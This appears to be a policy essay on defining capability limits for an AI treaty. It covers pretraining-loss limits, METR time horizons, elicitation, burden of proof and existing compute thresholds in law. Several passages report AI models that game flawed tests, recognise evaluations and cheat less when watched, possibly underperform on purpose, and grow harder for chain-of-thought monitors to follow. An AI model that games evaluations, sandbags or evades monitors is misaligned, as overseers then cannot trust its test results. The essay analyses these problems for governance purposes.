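*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

If loss keeps falling at the recent rate from that model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks, in February 2027, and 0.68 in about four months, in March. At the older rate, 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half and 0.68 more than two years. At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, which is very little time for companies to negotiate, let alone governments.

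The bend might be partly an artefact, as Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, has suggested. OpenAI admits that the held-out text is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts that this explains the curve but mentions another possible distortion. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict and the loss per token rises. The curve would then understate the progress OpenAI made before 2026, and the true acceleration would be smaller than sevenfold. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it cannot account for a bend in 2026.

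### One text, two tokenizers

Tokenizers cause more trouble when the models come from different companies. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same 1,000-byte text. Total loss is −ln of the probability a model assigns to the whole text, so the two models predict it equally well.

| | Tokens in the text | Loss per token | Loss per byte | Under a limit of 0.70 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
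| First model | 250 | 200 ÷ 250 = 0.80 | 0.20 | allowed |
| Second model | 350 | 200 ÷ 350 = 0.57 | 0.20 | forbidden |

Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. A developer could also raise its loss per token by switching to longer tokens, without making its model worse. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens solves both problems. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. Davidmanheim accepted that the wording left room for the adjustment, but thought that a company acting in good faith would not leave its rivals to explain why a common rule had to change to be fair.

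Measuring loss per byte still leaves open which text to use. A model may predict code very well and medical notes badly, and a Chinese character usually takes three bytes where an English letter takes one. Under a limit, each developer would want a text that its own models predict badly. The published curves show how much two loss scales can differ. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, yet the two models score 179.4 and 176.4 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The three-point gap may be partly due to method, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and the OpenAI model in its public version.

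### Same loss, different ability

Those Anthropic figures come from Kaplan, who replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool, and according to 机器之心 he considers it a much better guide to capability than total training compute. But he argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One is that loss leaves out everything developers add through reinforcement learning after pretraining. 机器之心 gives his comparisons, with scores on Anthropic's index:

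| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss.

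Over a wider range, loss and ability do move together. Anthropic's models since June 2026 run from Fable 5, with a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, to an unreleased November model with a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. In between, a lower loss goes with a higher score in every case but one. Pachocki also proposed "other measurements" alongside perplexity. But a ban needs to sort individual models correctly, and a limit on loss fails to do so when one developer has put much more work into post-training than another. The limit would also loosen over time as post-training improved, just as a compute cap would loosen as pretraining improved.

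### Raising the loss on purpose

Another drawback, according to Kaplan, is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer under a limit could change that schedule, train partly towards a goal other than predicting the next token, or leave the test text in a format the model is not used to. Kaplan argues that none of this need weaken the model after reinforcement learning. Customers would not complain, because they do not choose a model for its pretraining loss. To score worse on a capability index, by contrast, a company has to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

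Loss also depends on how confident a model is, as well as how often it is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) demonstrates mathematically that the more accurate of two models can have the worse perplexity. For example, two models might answer questions that each have two possible answers:

- A cautious model picks the right answer 90% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6. Its loss is 0.55.
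- A bolder model is right 80% of the time and gives its choice a probability of 0.8. Its loss is 0.50.

The bolder model is less accurate but would reach a falling limit first. Inspectors could correct for a model that is uniformly too cautious by rescaling its probabilities before scoring it. A change to the training schedule would be harder to correct for, because inspectors would have to know what the loss would have been without it.

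Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, made the same objection about easy manipulation on the day Pachocki published. Davidmanheim replied that pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be trivial. He may be right about companies that compete for the best pretrained model and would rather not interfere with an expensive run. But a government that has promised not to build such a model has more reason to hide one, and the manipulation is easy.

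### Whether the limit would make training more dangerous

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to pretrain smaller models and then use far more reinforcement learning. They might move next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not count it. He thinks this shift to reinforcement learning could be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards, and a mistake in one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task.

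As evidence, Kaplan published the results of an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 (the smallest), 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models that started from stronger pretraining behaved better, but four models is a very small sample, and he called the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

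OpenAI has the opposite worry, because it found that as models' loss falls, they can do more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. But he argues that pretraining will also improve the models used as monitors. A treaty's drafters don't have to decide which worry is greater, because neither, even if correct, would make it safe to limit one stage of training and leave the other free.

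Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures:

- capability scores after post-training
- tests of whether a model can evade its monitors
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much people are still involved

Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and examine unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to accepting such evaluators. A developer would also wait some days before using a new model for AI research. The list of measures covers more of the danger than a limit on loss alone, but it would be harder to write as a single prohibition, and Kaplan does not give a figure at which development must stop.

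### From a company pact to a treaty

On 30 November, after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive and president published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the post backs perplexity as the shared measure. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI has not proposed a treaty, and the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A ban could use the same measure without letting the limits loosen, but it would still need to answer those questions.

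The best feature of a loss limit for a treaty is that it gives a warning during the training run. Developers can measure loss throughout pretraining, so a treaty could require them to stop when it reached, say, 0.73. Many capability tests, by contrast, need a finished model. The rule would also have to cover later training, or a developer could stop pretraining just above 0.73 and do the rest under the name of post-training.

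A loss limit is harder to check than a compute limit. A company that rents out chips can count FLOP without seeing the model, but measuring loss requires running the model on an agreed text. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it would be unlikely to give to a Chinese laboratory. Two governments could jointly choose a text and keep it secret until the test, but each would still have to let somebody run its most valuable model on it. A specialised model might also pass the test despite being dangerous. For example, a model trained mostly on genetic sequences could have a high loss on ordinary prose or code even if it was very good at designing viruses.

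A limit on loss also does not restrict chips or research into better methods. Stein-Perlman objected that under such a limit companies would keep developing better algorithms, and that the pause would probably end suddenly if China stole them. If China joined the treaty, each side would have the same worry about the other. A government that withdrew could train a model far beyond the limit in a single run, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts chips and research. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research, or make them wait before using new models.

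A treaty could still use loss as an extra warning sign on runs that inspectors already supervise because of their size. A developer can easily make a strong model's loss look high, but it is hard to make a weak model's loss look low on text the developer has never seen. Inspectors could therefore treat a low loss as sufficient reason to stop a run. If the loss was high, they would still have to test what the model can do before letting the run continue.

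## What experiments show about capability tests

Regulators using a compute filter or a loss alarm would still need a capability test for the hard cases. Under a ban, a test score could determine whether a project worth billions of dollars may continue, so the developer's lawyers and rival governments would scrutinize every step that produced it. Evaluators have tested leading models for years, partly because companies' own safety policies use capability thresholds, and their work provides a fair amount of evidence about how reliable the scores are.

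### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage on a benchmark tells a legislator very little. METR instead reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. A treaty could borrow the unit directly and forbid any model with a time horizon above, say, 24 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

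1. METR collects tasks whose results a program can check. Most of the 170 tasks in the original set come from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes just under an hour, and speeding up a trading simulation by rewriting it for graphics chips takes eight.
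2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
3. Testers connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and passes back the results. They choose and adjust the scaffold on a small practice set of tasks, then run the model six times on every task in a separate, larger set.
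4. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated its way to a good score, and rescore them.
5. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve passes 50%.

The work takes at least one or two weeks per model. The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was about one-fifth of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time, which makes s about 0.86.

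With that value, a model with a 24-hour time horizon would complete about 80% of five-hour tasks, 20% of tasks that take a person 120 hours (three working weeks), and 10% of tasks that take 300 hours. The last two figures are extrapolations, because the longest task in the original set took about 30 hours, but they show that a 24-hour limit would not confine a model to a day's work. A developer could run many copies and keep the successes, though how much that helps depends on whether failures are due to chance. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

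### How far the number can move

In March 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A 24-hour limit falls well inside that interval, so the test could not have settled whether the model was legal. At the rate of progress METR had estimated in January, a doubling about every 131 days, going from the low end of the interval to the high end would take nearly sixteen months. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is wide because the test had few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long those tasks take people.

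The interval also leaves out some sources of error. METR treats the human times as exact, although they come from a few people per task. Of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the original set, 286 succeeded, and the method ignores the time spent on the failures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that counting the failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at 15 hours might have a true horizon of 6.5 or 34.5 hours.

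Even if task times were measured perfectly, the treaty would have to specify whose time counts. When METR asked people to fix problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor forty hours might therefore take a maintainer two to eight. METR's published horizons are closer to the contractor's figure, because its tasks assume no prior knowledge of the project. A developer accused of exceeding a limit would prefer the maintainer's figure, because it is lower.

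The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). In November it moved to harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on the new tasks and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the best models should have gone from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 in February to roughly 70 by November. Probably either the earlier estimate was too high or the new tasks are harder for their length. A treaty that set a threshold of 24 hours without naming the task set would let each government pick the set that suited it.

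### Tasks that no program can score

According to the title of METR's November update, AI abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. They are harder to measure partly because they now include judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks METR added. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

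These results suggest that a high time horizon on checkable tasks is weaker evidence of research ability than it seems. Researchers also have to choose which questions to pursue, and it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. Other comparisons also suggest that test results overstate how well models do ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found for its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. That comparison is rough because Naam converts index scores into METR horizons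 instead of using METR's own measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

How well test scores predict real-world performance depends on the ability being tested. A program can check whether an attacker got into a computer, so a good score on hacking tasks probably carries over to real attacks. For the automation of AI research, which MIRI's draft is designed to prevent, a limit based on checkable tasks would take effect well before models could run a research programme. Supporters of a ban might welcome the early trigger, but they would have to defend it against developers who could show that their model still fails at ordinary office work.

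### One model, two scores

A score also depends on elicitation, meaning how testers draw out a model's abilities. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of small interactive environments. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard set-up and 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, as quoted by Mowshowitz. If a treaty banned models that scored above 80%, GPT-6.2 Astra would be legal under the first result and illegal under the second. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, just below that limit, and may be able to score higher.

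Drafters could require the standard set-up, which treats all developers alike and lets outsiders repeat the test, but the score would partly reflect how well a model suits that set-up. Or they could count the best score anyone can get with any set-up. This is closer to the danger, since a government or a criminal would use the best set-up available, but someone may find a better one after inspectors have approved the model. The developer's own engineers are best placed to look for it. They want high scores today because high scores sell models, but under a ban they would want low ones.

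METR's procedure partly solves this. Its testers adjust the scaffold on practice tasks and then leave it unchanged for the real ones, so they can't tailor it to the answers. A treaty could give independent testers a fixed budget of time and compute for this work and treat the result as the least the model can do. The limit would then have to be lower than the capability the treaty forbids, by some margin. For GPT-6.2 Astra, only a limit of 70% or lower on the standard set-up would have caught a model capable of 100%. One model is not enough to set the margin for all models.

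Testers need the developer's help. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum report on the practices of the leading AI companies, notes that a low score on a biology test may only mean that the model refused to answer. To find out what the model could do, testers need a version that doesn't refuse, and only the developer can easily supply one.

Scores can also be too high. Step 4 of METR's procedure exists because models sometimes exploit a flaw in the test. Such a run is weak evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure, so a developer could fairly ask inspectors to discard it. Reviewers would then have to decide which successes among thousands of runs were legitimate, and each decision could affect the verdict.

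### How quickly tests wear out

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, the test was too easy to measure the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra with its adapted set-up. The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, stayed useful a little longer. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. METR's tasks became too easy nearly as fast. In January 2026, METR said that even its enlarged set had few tasks the newest models could not do. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

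Treaties take years to negotiate, so a current test named in one would probably be too easy to measure the strongest models by the time the treaty took effect. The test could still enforce a ban if it were accurate near the ban's limit, just as a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms can enforce a limit of 100. If the ban's limit is below what today's models can do, existing tests already cover it. The ban would also remove the main reason tests become outdated, which is that developers keep building stronger models.

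Testing for a limit above today's models would require writing and timing tasks harder than any in use. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated in 2025 that models would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach that length around September 2027. Timing 50 month-long tasks on five people each would take 41,750 hours of skilled work, about 17 times as much as METR used for its original set, and more if half the attempts failed again. Evaluators could not time tasks for a limit defined as superhuman, because no person could complete them.

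A treaty could avoid naming a specific test by naming a reference model, preferably one that anyone can download, and forbidding models that outperform it. Developers often make a similar comparison between a new model and an older one they have already judged safe, which Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. When a test stopped being useful, inspectors would run both models on a new one. This revives the 2023 open letter's idea of "more powerful than GPT-4", but with a reference that rivals can run. Drafters would still have to decide how to treat a model that is better than the reference at programming but worse at chemistry, and the limit would rise slightly each time people found a better way to use the reference model.

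### When a model recognises the test

Alignment evaluations test what a model does when given a choice, for instance whether it deceives its user or resists being shut down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Evaluators call this "evaluation awareness".

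A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may still behave as it would otherwise, so the 96% does not show that the results were wrong. Anthropic tried to measure how often this awareness mattered. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an AI judge used readings of the model's internal state to rate each audit transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

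A small experiment did find a large change in behaviour when a model was told it was in a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), models worked in an environment that offered an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the experimenter added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days and used one environment. Fable 5.2 also still cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, so the low rate seems to apply mainly to situations that look like traps.

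A model's ability to recognise tests weakens some prohibitions much more than others. Two of the precursor traits in the Sanders and Casar bill are deceiving humans and subverting commands to shut down, and a test for either depends on the model behaving as it would outside the laboratory. A clause about hacking or chemistry relies on tests of the model's best performance, which usually doesn't change when the model recognises the test. A model might also deliberately underperform on a capability test, although CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's research, says that AISI had seen this only when testers prompted it.

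### Showing that an ability is present or absent

One success can be enough to show that a model is able to break into a well-defended test network, if reviewers confirm that it did not cheat. A failure shows much less, because the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold, another prompt or another hundred attempts.

Statistics can deal with the part of this that is luck. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, testers can say with 95% confidence that its chance of success per attempt is below

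1 − 0.05^(1/n)

METR makes six attempts at each task. A model that fails all six could still have a success rate of up to 39%. Testers need about 300 failures in a row to lower that upper limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. Even low success rates matter when an attacker can keep trying, since someone who tries 300 times at a 1% success rate will almost certainly succeed at least once. Repeating a test also can't rule out that the model would have succeeded with a different set-up.

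A ban therefore has to say who must prove what. It could forbid a model once inspectors show that it has the dangerous ability, or forbid it until the developer shows that it doesn't. With uncertain tests the two wordings give very different results:

| Test result | Limit in the treaty | If inspectors must prove the model is over it | If the developer must prove it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6: 12 hours, interval 5.3 to 66 | time horizon of 24 hours | allowed | forbidden |
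| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up only: 70.3% | 80% | allowed | forbidden, unless the developer can rule out a better set-up |
| The same model with the adapted set-up: 100% | 80% | forbidden | forbidden |
| A model that fails a hacking task six times out of six | success rate of 10% | allowed | forbidden, because the rate could be 39% |

Who bears the burden of proof changes the effective limit. If every interval had the same proportions as the one for Opus 4.6, inspectors could prove that a model exceeded a 24-hour limit only if its estimate was at least about 54 hours, while a developer could prove that its model was under the limit only if the estimate was about 4.4 hours or less. The second figure is probably too low, because shorter tasks are easier to measure. Even so, deciding who bears the burden of proof would affect the ban more than choosing between a 20-hour and a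 30-hour limit.

Criminal courts normally require the prosecution to prove its case, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an AI model had passed a line this blurred. Medicines regulators instead require a company to show that a drug is acceptably safe before selling it. A ban could follow the regulators' approach, as Tegmark suggests, and keep criminal penalties for training without permission, which is much easier to prove.

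Developers who had to show that a model lacks an ability would not have to test every possible attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments that look for a bottleneck, a skill without which the attack fails. If experts agree that novices can't make a biological weapon without practical laboratory skills, and a model does not help novices acquire those skills, the developer has a decent argument that the model does not enable the attack. This argument depends on the experts having identified the bottlenecks correctly. A developer can also simulate a large part of the attack with two groups of novices, one with the model and one without, and compare how far they get.

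Evaluators also need evidence that a model with low scores did not underperform on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and it asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about the model and the tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that both steps increased its confidence in the results. Both may be harder to rely on in a treaty. Reviewing a model's reasoning requires a model that reasons in readable text, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers follow a model's work are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. The checklist requires trusting the developer's answers, which a rival government may not do. Companies may also keep the supporting evidence secret,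 as Anthropic did with most of what METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Testing before the model is finished

Testers can examine a model only after someone has at least partly built it. By then there is a file of parameters that an employee could copy, a foreign intelligence service could steal, or the developer could use in its own research.

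Supporters of capability tests can reply that these tests come closer than compute or loss to measuring what people are worried about. Inspectors could also test a model during training, using the copies that developers save along the way, called checkpoints, and stop the run at a warning level well below the limit.

The evidence for this plan is better than the wide error bars suggest. Most of the errors in time horizons push all models up or down together, so they distort the trend much less than the level. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Forecasts have also done reasonably well. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. By March Cotra thought this guess was much too low, but METR's figure in November was 27 hours, though on a new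 set of tasks.

The margin needed between the warning level and the limit depends on how much a model can improve between tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If the limit were 24 hours, a warning level of 10 hours would leave room for one proportional jump of that size. At the pace METR reported in November, the industry would take about four and a half months to get from 10 hours to 24, and a round of tests takes one or two weeks. But Opus 4.6 made an equivalent jump in a single release, so inspectors would have to test models during training rather than wait for each release.

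A margin also gives less warning at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between two minutes and half an hour are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A ban with a limit of thirty minutes and a warning level of three minutes would give almost no warning.

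Tests of early checkpoints can also be misleading. Frontier Model Forum notes that a benchmark may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning, a form of post-training. Inspectors would have to copy each checkpoint, briefly post-train the copy and test it, which would make every test slower and more expensive. The plan also assumes that abilities grow gradually. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that they "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its safety argument. Time horizons have grown fairly smoothly from one model to the next since 2019, but this is weak evidence about what happens within a single run several times larger than any before it.

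The treaty would also need a rule for a checkpoint that reaches the warning level. If the developer may keep it, a government that leaves the treaty can resume training from that point with most of the work done. If the developer must delete it, inspectors have to confirm that no copy survives.

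## Limits already used in law, company policy and contracts

Governments and AI companies have used compute and capability thresholds since 2023, and OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into a contract in 2019. Almost none of these limits stopped anyone from building a model. They triggered reports, tests, security measures or payments, so a developer who crossed one lost some time and money and carried on. The record therefore shows how a limit's wording works when crossing it has minor consequences, but not how many developers would hide a project, or how hard governments would fight over a definition, if crossing it meant shutting the project down. Wording that caused problems in these cases would probably cause more under a ban.

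### Compute thresholds in US and EU law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first to use a compute threshold, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records. Companies had to tell the federal government about any training run above 10^26 operations, including planned runs, and hand over the results of their safety tests. The order counted "integer or floating-point operations", so developers couldn't avoid the threshold by calculating in whole numbers. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. This is one way to catch a small model that specialises in designing viruses, though officials and developers would have to agree on what "primarily" means.

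| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP, all training included | notice to the European Commission, risk assessment, incident reports | in force, and the Commission can fine companies |
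| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | published safety plans, incident reports | in force |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 operations | published safety plans, incident reports | due to take effect in January 2027 |

The executive order's threshold stayed precise, but it lasted less than fifteen months and probably never applied to a model on the market. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest model for 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, as the largest for 2024, both below the order's threshold. In its last days, the Biden administration also used 10^26 FLOP to decide which models needed export controls. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The new government could cancel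 both limits without having to reinterpret the numbers.

The EU put its threshold into legislation, which is harder to undo. The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials could spend months arguing over whether a model meets that definition, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

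The Act allows exceptions to its threshold in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include benchmark results, number of users and model size. A treaty could likewise use a number for ordinary cases and official judgement for exceptions. It would have to decide the exceptions earlier, because the Act lets a developer finish a model before arguing about it.

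The Commission's rule for modified models has a gap that matters little when the duty is paperwork but would need fixing in a ban. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is 1.3 × 10^24, or thirteen times the post-training that MIRI's draft would allow. Three companies that each added 30% in turn would nearly double the original compute without any of them crossing the threshold.

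### Pressure to raise the EU's threshold

The figure of 10^25 has not changed, and European governments have argued about whether it still covers the right models. In August 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the figure and adding a way for developers to rebut it, which suggests they found the Act's existing exception too narrow. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that it had still not committed to doing so.

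The argument for raising the EU's threshold does not apply to a ban. The Act's threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, and as the best models improve, there is less reason to count a model trained with 10^25 FLOP among them. A ban concerns an absolute level of danger, so its threshold has to fall as better methods reach that level with less compute. But a government whose leading company is just above the threshold will want to raise it in either case. The French and German position shows that this pressure arises even under the EU's rules, which don't forbid anything at 10^25 FLOP.

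According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the act that amended the EU's AI law in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI by 12 to 16 months and rolled back nothing already in force, which would include the compute threshold. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). None of the other limits has come with such strong powers to check compliance. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when it began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

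It is less clear which models the Commission may look at. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI found that a model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may still fall under the AI Act, but lawyers have to debate this because product laws usually cover what companies sell. A ban should apply from the start of training, since a system that never leaves the laboratory can be as dangerous as one on sale.

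### California and New York

California's legislature first passed SB 1047, in 2024. Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, with its own duties. This fixed number is easier to apply than the EU's one-third threshold, because the company doesn't need to know how much compute went into the original model. Some versions of the bill also covered models as capable as those at the threshold, however little compute they used. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* called this clause "a bit of a fudge" but said a fast-moving industry sometimes needs one. The clause would have kept the threshold useful as methods improved, but it would also have led to disputes about which models are similar.

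Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and questioned whether regulation should be based on a model's cost and the number of computations needed to develop it. A year later he signed SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and has no clause about similar models.

SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving compute to a later stage. But as McCandlish pointed out, the threshold of 10^26 operations misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so California's duties for each new frontier model would not apply to them. The legislature has not changed the threshold, and some of the models it was written for now fall below it.

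New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, dealt with part of this problem by also covering any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. A ban would need a similar clause to close the gap that the Commission's guidelines leave for parent models. Neither state has inspectors who can count a company's FLOP, so officials rely mainly on what companies publish and report, and on employees who speak up.

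### How many models the thresholds catch

The more models a compute threshold covers, the more regulators it needs and the more companies will lobby against it. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed such thresholds. They assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30 to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest.

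| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
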